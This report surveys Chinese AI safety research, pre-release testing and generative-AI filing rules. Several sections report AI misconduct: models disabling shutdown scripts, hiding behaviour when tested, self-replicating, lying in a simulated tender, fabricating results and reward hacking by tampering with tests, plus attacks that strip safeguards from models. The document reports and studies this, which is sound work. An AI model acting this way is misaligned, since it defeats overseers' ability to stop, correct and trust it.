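# Safety research and pre-release testing in Chinese AI development

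## Terms, institutions and kinds of safety test

Chinese companies build some of the most capable AI models in the world, and many let anyone download them. Chinese rules require a safety assessment before a company opens a generative AI service to the public, and some developers and state-backed laboratories run further tests of their own. These tests differ greatly in what they look for and how much outsiders can see, which raises the question of how to tell whether anyone tested a Chinese model rigorously before its release.

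Assessing a developer's safety testing requires knowing whether anyone ran the test, whether anyone published the result, and whether anyone independent of the developer confirmed it. A company may test carefully and publish nothing, or publish an impressive score that no outsider has reproduced. In China, the usual word for what a safety test examines is ambiguous, so a reader must first establish what the test covered.

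### Anquan

Mandarin has one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually concerns accidents and unforeseen behaviour while "security" concerns deliberate attack, so a translator has to choose. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard for generative AI services has "security" in its original English title. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed this to "safety" in their version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), reasoning that the text mostly deals with accidents and unforeseen problems.

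Neither English word conveys the political meaning. The first entry in the standard's list of 31 risks is incitement to subvert state power. The translators' note to CSET's translation of *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a companion draft on training data, describes the scope as including people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule.

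The range is widest in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the current guidance from the national cybersecurity standards committee. Within four pages, it lists all of these as "inherent" anquan risks: a model that makes things up, an attacker's hidden instructions that lead a model to output illegal information, a backdoor in the weights, foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and a model that deceives its evaluators or refuses its user's instructions.

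*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment on how the Chinese term for "safe/secure" gained its broad meaning. When the Communist Party called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. The same term later came to cover the worry about AI escaping human direction. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's July 2026 forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, points out that "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's speech that month was, she writes, his first known mention of loss of control (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Institutional overlap has probably also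 contributed to the breadth of these terms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates public AI services, is also the country's main online censorship office, and it guides the cybersecurity committee's work on AI.

In one example from August 2026, Z.ai, a start-up also known by its older name Zhipu (智谱), launched GLM-5.3 but held back the downloadable version for two weeks. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that, when the company released the download, it said it had added two weeks of "comprehensive anquan assessment". Taken alone, the phrase could mean checking answers for forbidden content, which the national standard also calls a safety assessment. It could also mean searching for vulnerabilities and backdoors, or watching whether the model slips out of human control.

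The context narrows it down. Z.ai tied the extra weeks to the model's skill at cybersecurity, and according to ChinaZ's *智谱发布 GLM-5.3，自称编程的开源模型* the aim was to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence. So the likeliest reading is a fourth one, a check against misuse. The phrase still leaves open which tests the company ran and what result would have stopped the release. (The same short news item also uses anquan for the model's defensive skills, and for a review that the licence imposes on very large companies that want to resell the model as a service.)

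Specialists disagree in this way over the word *anquan*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan* that proposed testing during model development. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence of a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on catastrophic risk. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville objected that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the national standard, which lists political risks first, and that the pledge should probably be interpreted with that standard in mind.

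Colville's evidence shows that the signatories knew the political meaning well. It doesn't show that this was the only meaning they had in mind, and Colville himself describes work that suggests it wasn't. In *_China_Chatbot_26*, a newsletter from the following week, he reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had just tested Chinese and Western models for the same hazards and left political content off its list. The label alone can't establish what a developer tested, so a description of the test is needed.

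### Four kinds of test

A content-safety test checks whether a model produces output that Chinese rules forbid, or refuses questions it should answer. Under the national standard, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the sampled output must be free of them. Colville, for example, asked a DeepSeek model five times to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. It returned a template in line with the Party's position three times and a full, fairly neutral answer twice. A Chinese regulator would very likely count the neutral answers as failures. The split also suggests that asking each question only once is a noisy way to test. The 31 risks include no specific entry for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, though a catch-all for other illegal content could cover some of that, so a high pass rate is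 very weak evidence that a model would refuse such help.

A security test checks whether an outsider can tamper with a model, steal from it or hijack it. One example is a backdoor inspection, which the national standard requires at regular intervals. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody has planted, behaves normally until a particular input appears. Security tests are the closest to ordinary cybersecurity work, but the methods don't carry over directly. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the research institute CAICT, describes AI as harder to test than traditional networks and data, with defences still at an exploratory stage.

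A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give real help to someone trying to cause serious harm. In ExploitBench, for example, the model has to work out the cause of a real software vulnerability and then demonstrate a working exploit. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on this test, against 24.4 percent for its predecessor. On CyberGym, another test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5 percent, slightly above the 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. Z.ai published these scores as a selling point, but they also measure how much the model could help an attacker. To count as safety results, they would need to come with a statement of what level is too high and what safeguards apply.

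Loss-of-control tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. TC260 describes reports of models that kept working after a shutdown order, in some cases by editing or disabling the shutdown script. To test for this, a tester can give the model a long task, order it to stop halfway, and check whether the script is intact. TC260 also describes models that recognised a test environment, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then lowered their performance or concealed what they had done. It accepts that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluation. A model may pass because it is well behaved or because it noticed the test.

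### Marks of a rigorous test

Dangerous-capability tests and loss-of-control tests deal with severe risks, meaning large-scale harm through misuse of an advanced model or through loss of control. A developer's statement that it tested a model is not enough information to judge the testing, especially for these risks. Six features distinguish a rigorous test from a reassuring claim in a launch announcement.

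1. The tester states the threat: who might do what with the model, or what the model might do by itself. "Could an attacker with modest skills use it to exploit known flaws in a browser?" is a threat. "Is it safe?" isn't.

2. Somebody fixes the threshold before seeing the score. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts in this way, by identifying the capability levels that matter. Without such a line a developer can call any score acceptable afterwards. Is 54.4 percent on ExploitBench a pass? By itself the number gives no way to know.

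3. The test covers the version that people will actually get. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the later stages of training, yet its ExploitBench score more than doubled. A test of the older version would have badly misled anyone who relied on it. The national standard goes some way here, since providers must have a mechanism for repeating their in-house assessment after important updates.

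4. The result arrives before the release, while it can still change the decision.

5. The developer publishes the result, with enough of the method for a reader to judge it. The usual place is a system card, a document that comes out with a model and reports its tests, results and safeguards. The transparency clause of the national standard obliges providers to disclose the limitations of a service and summary information about its models. Test results aren't on that list.

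6. Someone independent confirms it. The main American government body for AI testing found that many leading models perform differently under independent verification than in their developers' own reports, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, point out, though the size of the gap varies. Independence comes in degrees. A third-party evaluation that the developer commissions is worth more than a self-report and less than a test that the developer had no hand in.

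A test can have some of these features and lack others. The content rules specify the risks and the 90 percent threshold in advance, which is more than many voluntary tests of severe risk do. According to Sheehan, as cited by Colville, CAC staff themselves also question new models about the most sensitive political topics of the day, so an outside check can take place without the public seeing a result. If a developer publishes no test results, that is therefore only weak evidence that its models were not tested.

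### Open weights

A model's weights are the parameters that determine its output for a given input. Meinhardt and colleagues call a model open-weight when anyone may download, use and modify its weights, and so run it outside the developer's app or programming interface. Most of the best-known Chinese developers release open-weight models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public repository, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers.

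Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't take them back. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. TC260 warns that people who hold copies of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and no single update will repair every copy.

A good part of a Chinese AI service's safety also depends on measures outside the model. The national standard requires providers to screen what users type, employ monitoring staff and warn users that repeated illegal input will lead to suspension. A downloaded model comes with none of these safeguards. Colville reports, for example, that DeepSeek's web version often cuts off a question about Tiananmen and suggests changing the subject, while the same company's model, run locally, gives a longer and carefully guided answer.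 Testing the hosted service is therefore different from testing the downloaded model. To assess severe risks, a tester would also want to know what the model can do after someone has deliberately trained away its refusals.

Outsiders can examine open weights without the developer's permission, whereas TC260 describes the safeguards of closed models as opaque and difficult to audit from outside. Open weights therefore make independent confirmation easier, but it comes too late to stop the release unless the developer gave testers earlier access.

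### Who is who

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of public AI services and decides on their filing (备案), the registration a service needs before launch.
- TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. It issued its latest framework on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).
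- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the industry ministry. It joined the CAC and the state economic planner in issuing a policy on AI agents in May 2026, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under MIIT that has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution that develops AI and also publishes safety tests, including tests for severe risks.
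- Concordia AI is a research group on AI safety and governance with offices in Beijing and Singapore.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
- Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu (Ernie) are the large technology companies among the main developers.
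- DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), MiniMax and StepFun are the main start-ups. Z.ai and Zhipu are the same company, and Chinese reports still mostly use the older name.

These groups overlap. The drafting organisations of the national standard include Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside universities, state research centres and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Some of the companies that must pass the content-safety test therefore helped to write it.

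## What Chinese research groups have published

Because academics have to publish and developers can keep their test results private, the research literature is the easiest place to see whether Chinese scientists study severe risks, which ones, and on whose models.

### Counting the papers

The main count of this research comes from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which covers papers and preprints on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models plus specialised systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The average rose from 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the next six, for a total of roughly 130.

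In 2025 Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote that the volume of Chinese AI safety research had more than doubled within a year. His op-ed, *China is taking AI safety seriously*, appeared in the group's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia released the 2026 edition of its report on 14 July 2026, with an interactive database. Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, went through the database for *Nathan Goes to China* and found 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of 2026, three to four times the rate of spring 2024.

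Labenz also describes the rise since 2023 as more than tenfold, starting from "a couple" of papers a month. Concordia's own figure for most of that year was 6 a month, so the increase was probably closer to eight- to tenfold. His comparison with the United States is much less reliable because it is based on chatbot estimates, which ranged from 50 to a few hundred safety papers a month. He concludes that American output is some multiple of Chinese output but not ten times as large, which may well be right, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

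What counts as a paper matters more than the exact slope. For the 2024 edition, Concordia included work with a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors and sorted it by topic:

- alignment, which means getting a model's behaviour to match what people intend
- robustness, or resistance to deliberate attempts to break a model
- wider "systemic" risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks or chemistry, along with watermarks and the detection of fakes
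- monitoring, which covers both tests for dangerous abilities and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model

Alignment was the largest group of papers. Interpretability was a very small one, partly because Concordia left out papers on smaller models, which researchers use for much of their interpretability work. Concordia also left out military AI, and it left out the protection of model weights and data because it reads anquan more narrowly than Chinese regulators do.

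The themes had shifted by 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, picked out papers on the security of agents (systems that use a model and computer tools to carry out tasks with little supervision), interpretability and AI for science. Labenz adds work on robots, which he finds a little more typical of China than of America. In November 2025 one group showed that it could make robot-control models fail with manipulated inputs, and six months later it published a partial remedy.

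A count of papers by Chinese authors doesn't measure how much Chinese models have been tested. One of the robustness papers in the 2024 edition, by researchers from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, describes attacks on Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Groups counted as Chinese may also work outside China or for a foreign company. The 2024 list of leading groups includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were in the United States. The count also leaves out any tests that developers don't publish.

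### The groups and their lines of work

Concordia identified the groups behind the papers from the last two or three names on each one, which usually belong to the senior researchers who guided the work. It listed a group if one of its members was named in one of those positions on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified in spring 2024, mostly in universities and mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. The previous list had 13 groups but used a much lower threshold.

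Eight of the eleven had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who was among the most cited two percent in the field. Concordia took this as a sign that their safety work would be good. This is weak evidence at best, because such honours can be for work unrelated to safety, and Concordia itself calls the measures incomplete and lagging.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest single source of Chinese AI safety papers. It accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The laboratory also has a dedicated programme on safe and trustworthy AI. In 2024 its director and chief scientist, Zhou Bowen (周伯文), said that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line", which became the field's guiding slogan. Labenz says Chinese models are now visibly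 below that line, meaning that their safety lags behind their capability, and reports that the Chinese researchers he met don't much dispute this.

The laboratory's early tests reflect both meanings of anquan. Its SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions in categories such as biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on critical infrastructure. Another benchmark, FLAMES, tests for general harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory also trains the InternLM family of models.

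At least two groups at Fudan University, also in Shanghai, have published safety research. The language-processing group has worked on watermarks, the safety of models that use tools, and "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. A second team, around Pan Xudong (潘旭东) and Yang Min (杨珉), produced the best-known Chinese studies of AI systems that copy themselves.

Tsinghua University in Beijing has several research groups. Huang Minlie (黄民烈) leads one that studies conversational AI and foundation models, and another specialises in attacks on models that process images and on systems of several models working together. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub with a five-member founding board, including a European professor who is moving to the university. Labenz attended the launch, where speakers said they hoped to become like two Western research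 hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. Presenters' slides showed the logos of METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute as prior work.

Yang Yaodong (杨耀东) at Peking University has written on alignment as a social problem and on ways for a weaker system to correct a stronger one. A separate laboratory there used a model's internal activity to identify how the model represented the beliefs of people in a story. Concordia found this kind of interpretability work scarce in 2024.

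Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In August 2025, researchers there published a method for reducing the damage that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) does to a model's safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists their paper. It also credits a body it calls the Beijing AI Safety Institute with a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, an agent program that spread rapidly through China in early 2026.

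Safety research no longer comes only from the two big hubs. The newsletter's selection for the summer of 2025 included papers from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, South China University of Technology in Guangzhou and Nankai University in Tianjin. Almost all of the researchers are professors, their students, or employees of a state-backed laboratory. China has barely any independent non-profit sector like the one in which much of Western AI safety research developed.

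A lack of funding explains much of that. ChinaTalk's article puts donations to Chinese charities at about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and most of the Chinese money goes to established causes such as health and education. A 2016 law on foreign non-profits makes it hard for foreign donors to fill the gap. The author estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety amounts to $250 million to $600 million a year and says that independent Chinese work has "basically no money". The Tsinghua hub may be an early exception. Labenz heard that its funds came from neither the government nor the university, and guessed that they came from philanthropy.

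The funding probably affects which questions researchers choose as well as how many people work on them. A professor with a grant and a promotion committee has less freedom to pursue an odd idea than someone whom a single wealthy donor supports for ten years. Labenz asked one professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe over lunch. The professor said they didn't and asked whether Americans really did.

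### The China AI Safety and Development Association

From late 2023, a growing number of governments set up AI safety institutes, which then formed an international network without China. In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to join that network.

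The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and uses "association" instead of "network". "Network" is more accurate, because the organization's people already work at Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (a research institute that also trains models), CAICT and elsewhere. ChinaTalk points out that it has no budget or staff of its own.

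The Carnegie Endowment describes CnAISDA as a body that isn't set up to test models, whereas *Chinese AISI Counterparts* explains that the British and American institutes evaluate some AI systems themselves. Some CnAISDA members can test models, including CAICT, which had been doing so for years before the association was founded. CnAISDA therefore gave existing institutions a shared name to use abroad but didn't add a new laboratory.

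CnAISDA's influence so far comes mostly from bringing people together. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such meetings carry some weight because Chinese officials listen to senior academics, and the Carnegie Endowment treats the association's creation as important evidence of how China's debate on catastrophic risk is developing. But a developer's link with CnAISDA would not show whether anyone had tested its models.

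### Can the models copy themselves, and would they?

The best-known Chinese research on severe risks is about self-replication. If an AI system can set up a working copy of itself, switching off the original no longer stops it. Many researchers therefore treat self-replication as one of the "red lines" for loss of control.

In December 2024, Pan, Yang and colleagues at Fudan published *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. They built agents around two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, and told them to replicate themselves. The Llama agent produced a live, separate copy in 50 percent of trials and the Qwen agent in 90 percent. Neither model was among the strongest of its day. In a 2025 follow-up, the team tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves, including some with models of only 14 billion parameters,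 small enough to run on a personal computer.

The title of the first study slightly overstates the result. The researchers instructed the agents to copy themselves, gave them the tools to do it and controlled the computers involved. Copying files and starting a program is technically easier than breaking into somebody else's server, paying for computing power or staying hidden. The Fudan results are therefore good evidence that the models can copy themselves in easy conditions, but no evidence about whether a model would do so unprompted.

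Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory took up that second question in a 2025 paper, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put models in two situations where copying themselves might seem sensible, without ordering them to do so. In one, the load on a system suddenly spikes, and an extra copy could help monitor it. In the other, someone is cutting the resources the model runs on.

The team split self-replication into four stages: recognising that the situation calls for action, forming the intention to replicate, replicating successfully, and checking that the copy achieved the model's goal. This distinguishes a model that plans to copy itself and fails from one that could do so easily but never tries, which is a different problem. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards what the researchers call uncontrolled self-replication.

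A model that copies itself because someone is taking away its resources looks much more like it is resisting human control than one that adds copies of a service under heavy load. Human engineers often do the latter, and ordinary cloud software does it automatically. A model that does the same may simply be competent, as long as it had permission and stops at a reasonable number. The headline figure of "more than half" covers both situations, so it is not the share of models that would resist a shutdown.

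*Evaluation Faking*, another Fudan paper from May 2025, reports that some models behave more safely when they recognise a safety test, so all such results could understate bad behaviour. This effect does not easily explain a high rate of bad behaviour, but a model could also misbehave because it treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game.

Self-replication is only one part of the loss-of-control literature. Reuters reviewed more than 200 research papers and technical reports and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, replicated or pushed at their limits. The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* describes a 2026 case in which agents with models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities to win a simulated business tender, then doubled down when told to try again. Another agent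 hid its failure at a task by simulating the results and fabricating files.

Most of these cases came from controlled experiments, many of them designed to bring out failures, and not every team was Chinese. The reporters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown by itself. Because the reporters were looking for misbehaviour, their 20 studies can't be used to estimate how common it is. The studies do show that it occurs in several developers' models and in more than one kind of task.

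Experts who saw the cases differed in emphasis. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET thought the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape were there and said it was prudent to treat the results as a warning. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, didn't find the examples particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but worried that models would carry out the same misbehaviour more competently as they improve. If Mallen is right, a year-old test result is a poor guide to this year's model.

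### Building safeguards

Some groups try to fix the problems they measure. Two studies of protein models from the summer of 2025 are an example. These models work much like language models but produce proteins, so they are useful for designing medicines and potentially toxins.

In the first study, researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton assembled 429 toxins and viral proteins that earlier experiments had confirmed. They then tested whether widely used protein models would regenerate harmful proteins despite their safeguards. In the worst case, this succeeded up to 70 percent of the time. That figure is not an average, and generating a sequence is still far from producing the substance in a laboratory. But the result means that the existing safeguards on these models can't be relied on.

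In the second paper, a team at Zhejiang University developed a defence. They assembled a large database that links harmful proteins to safe ones by their biological properties, and used it to train models to prefer the safe ones. In the three protein models they tried, the risk of harmful output fell and the models kept their useful abilities. The two papers used different models, so their results don't show how well the Zhejiang defence would withstand the attack in the other study.

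Other teams try to protect open-weight models against retraining that removes their refusals. Researchers at South China University of Technology taught models to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant. A model asked how to make a bomb might explain how to make coffee. If someone later trains the model to comply, its general ability to follow instructions also breaks down, making it much less useful to the attacker.

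A group from Peking University and Tsinghua tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They report that their method erases information irreversibly, so that even retraining can't restore it, whereas older methods only suppress it. The method beat the alternatives on school-style science questions and on a standard set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

"Irreversibly" is a strong claim to make from results on two question sets. A determined attacker would have more time and could try more methods than a benchmark tests. The matter would be settled if an outside team tried hard to recover the knowledge and failed. The research still deserves attention because a safeguard of this kind would be part of the model people download.

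The most ambitious version of the idea has so far been presented only in a talk, which Labenz saw at an event around the 2026 World AI Conference. He searched for a paper and found none. The talk covered models that consist of many specialised parts, or "experts". The researchers claimed on a slide that harmful experts could be switched off or removed. A developer could then withhold the few experts that contain knowledge of how to make a pathogen and release the rest of the weights publicly. Labenz was struck by how closely the talk matched recent work by Anthropic and its partner AE Studio.

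### From papers to products

Safety methods help users only if developers build them into models, and some developers take part in the research. Alibaba staff wrote a paper with two universities on locating safety-related features inside language models. Tsinghua worked with the start-up 01.AI on automated attacks against AI search agents, and with the payments company Ant Group on a security framework for OpenClaw. The 2024 edition of Concordia's report includes a study of backdoors in shopping agents by the WeChat team and Peking University, and a ByteDance paper on unlearning that an American safety centre listed among the best safety papers of 2023.

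Of the 13 technical papers in the newsletter's selection from the summer of 2025, it names a commercial AI developer as a contributor to only two. It doesn't name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models. An editor picked this small sample, so it can't establish how much research those companies do, but it fits the general picture of a field based mainly in universities.

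One safety problem the companies clearly do work on themselves is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests meant to check its code. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the team concluded reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched" and follows inevitably from sustained training towards an imperfect goal. DeepSeek has worked on the same problem.

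Reward hacking drew interest beyond safety research because a coding agent that cheats its tests is a bad product, and customers notice quickly. It also matters for severe risks, since OpenAI named it as a main reason its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. Commercial and safety interests align much less on biological misuse and self-replication, where a safeguard costs money and may annoy legitimate users, and few customers would notice if it were missing.

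It is hard to tell whether the academic safeguards reach released models. The clearest link is inside Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in July 2025 published SafeWork-R1, a model trained for safety and ability together on Zhou's 45-degree principle. An Alibaba author on a paper is evidence that someone at Alibaba knows the method, but not that Qwen uses it. To show that, a developer would have to name the method in a model's documentation and report the model's performance with and without it. Colville finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests.

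The researchers may have more effect on the rules than on the products. In March 2026 TC260, the standards committee, set up a working group for AI safety and made Zhou its chair, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cyber emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to AI Safety in China, he called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. The committee's first list of priorities was more practical. It included agent safety, guardrails and data protection but had no separate entry for biological misuse or loss of control.

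In autumn 2025, Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇) of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing (吴少卿) of DeepSeek published an article in *Science* with a group of Chinese legal scholars. They urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about how they make their most advanced systems safe, and suggested more caution with frontier models because open-source releases could be misused. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published the same autumn, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, an international pledge on the safety of advanced AI, had yet fulfilled them.

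## The tests required before a public launch

A company must complete a set of tests before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. Normally only the company and the regulator see the results, whereas safety research in Chinese universities is voluntary and mostly public. The rules for the tests are public, though, and specific enough for anyone to work out what a pass means.

### Who has to file

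Since 15 August 2023, the legal basis for these tests has been China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven central government bodies issued them, including the internet regulator, the CAC. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API).

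Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures don't define that phrase. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, reads it broadly enough to include translation tools, coding assistants and customer-support bots. He writes for a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, so he has a commercial reason to be cautious, but a developer who wrongly assumes its service is exempt risks an order to suspend it.

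The CAC has turned these duties into two procedures. A company that developed, fine-tuned or deployed a model itself needs a full filing with the national CAC. A company whose app only calls another company's filed model registers with the local office. For example, a travel app that sends users' questions to Alibaba's hosted Qwen model would register, while a firm that downloads the Qwen weights, adapts them and offers the result to the public would have to file.

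By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 completed filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings rose from an average of about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These totals don't equal the number of models or companies in China, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes.

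The range of products is widening too. Seven of the filings in July and August 2026 were for generative AI that runs directly on phones, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Three more followed in the next two months, along with a service that imitates human companionship.

### From assessment to filing number

For a company that needs a full filing, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

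1. The company assesses its training data, its model and its safeguards against the standard for generative AI services. It can do this itself or hire a third party.
2. It writes a report. Under the 2024 version of the standard, TC260-003, the report marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. If the company did the work itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part all sign.
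3. It files its algorithm. This duty is older than the Interim Measures. The law firm Han Kun traces it to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and on synthetic media from January 2023.
4. It applies through the local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the filing.
5. Once the service is live, it displays the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

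In practice, filing works much more like an approval than the notification its name suggests, because the authorities take unfiled products offline. The Interim Measures, however, treat administrative permits as a separate matter.

The length of the review is hard to establish. Neither the Interim Measures nor the standard sets a deadline. The CAC publishes completed filings in two-month batches but doesn't say how many applications it refused, returned for changes or was still reviewing, so readers can't calculate a waiting time or a refusal rate from its notices. Sabio advises foreign companies to plan for the filing from the start, since it can affect the choice of model, the hosting and the launch date.

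The grounds for refusal are almost as unclear. TC260-003, issued by the Standardization Administration of China's cybersecurity committee, allows a report to conclude that the service meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all. A company that falls short on one point may explain what it has done and how it plans to comply, or show that a different measure has the same effect. The document doesn't state that "partially" means refusal, which leaves the reviewers a lot of discretion.

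The Interim Measures are clearer about penalties. Where no other law specifies a punishment, regulators can warn the provider, criticize it publicly and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC can also have other bodies take technical measures against a service from outside mainland China that breaks the rules.

Regulators use these powers. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a 2025 national campaign whose first phase targeted unfiled models, among other things. By June of that year, platforms in Shanghai had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline under the local regulator's guidance. The CAC put the total for the first phase of its 2026 campaign at over 14,000 AI products, according to a July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. According to Mondaq, local regulators mainly penalized failures to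 control content and failures to file or register.

Updates get less attention than launches. The standard requires a company to repeat its in-house assessment after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings and one change to an existing filing. It is very unlikely that only one of the more than 1,100 filed services changed its model in those two months. Some updates may count as new filings, but most are probably left to the developer's own judgement and tests.

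### What the standard tests

TC260-003 dates from February 2024. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says it sets a clear standard for the assessment that Article 17 requires. The successor to TC260-003, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it isn't binding in the way a law is. But its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade the reviewers in some other way.

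Both versions list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from incitement to subvert state power to violence, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to health, defamation and breaches of privacy
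- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine or finance, namely grossly inaccurate answers and answers that are no help to the user

The checks begin before training. A developer samples each proposed data source, such as a website or an open dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the developer samples the data again and rejects the source if it exceeds the same limit. The developer then filters the remaining data, and the assessment tests how well the filtering worked.

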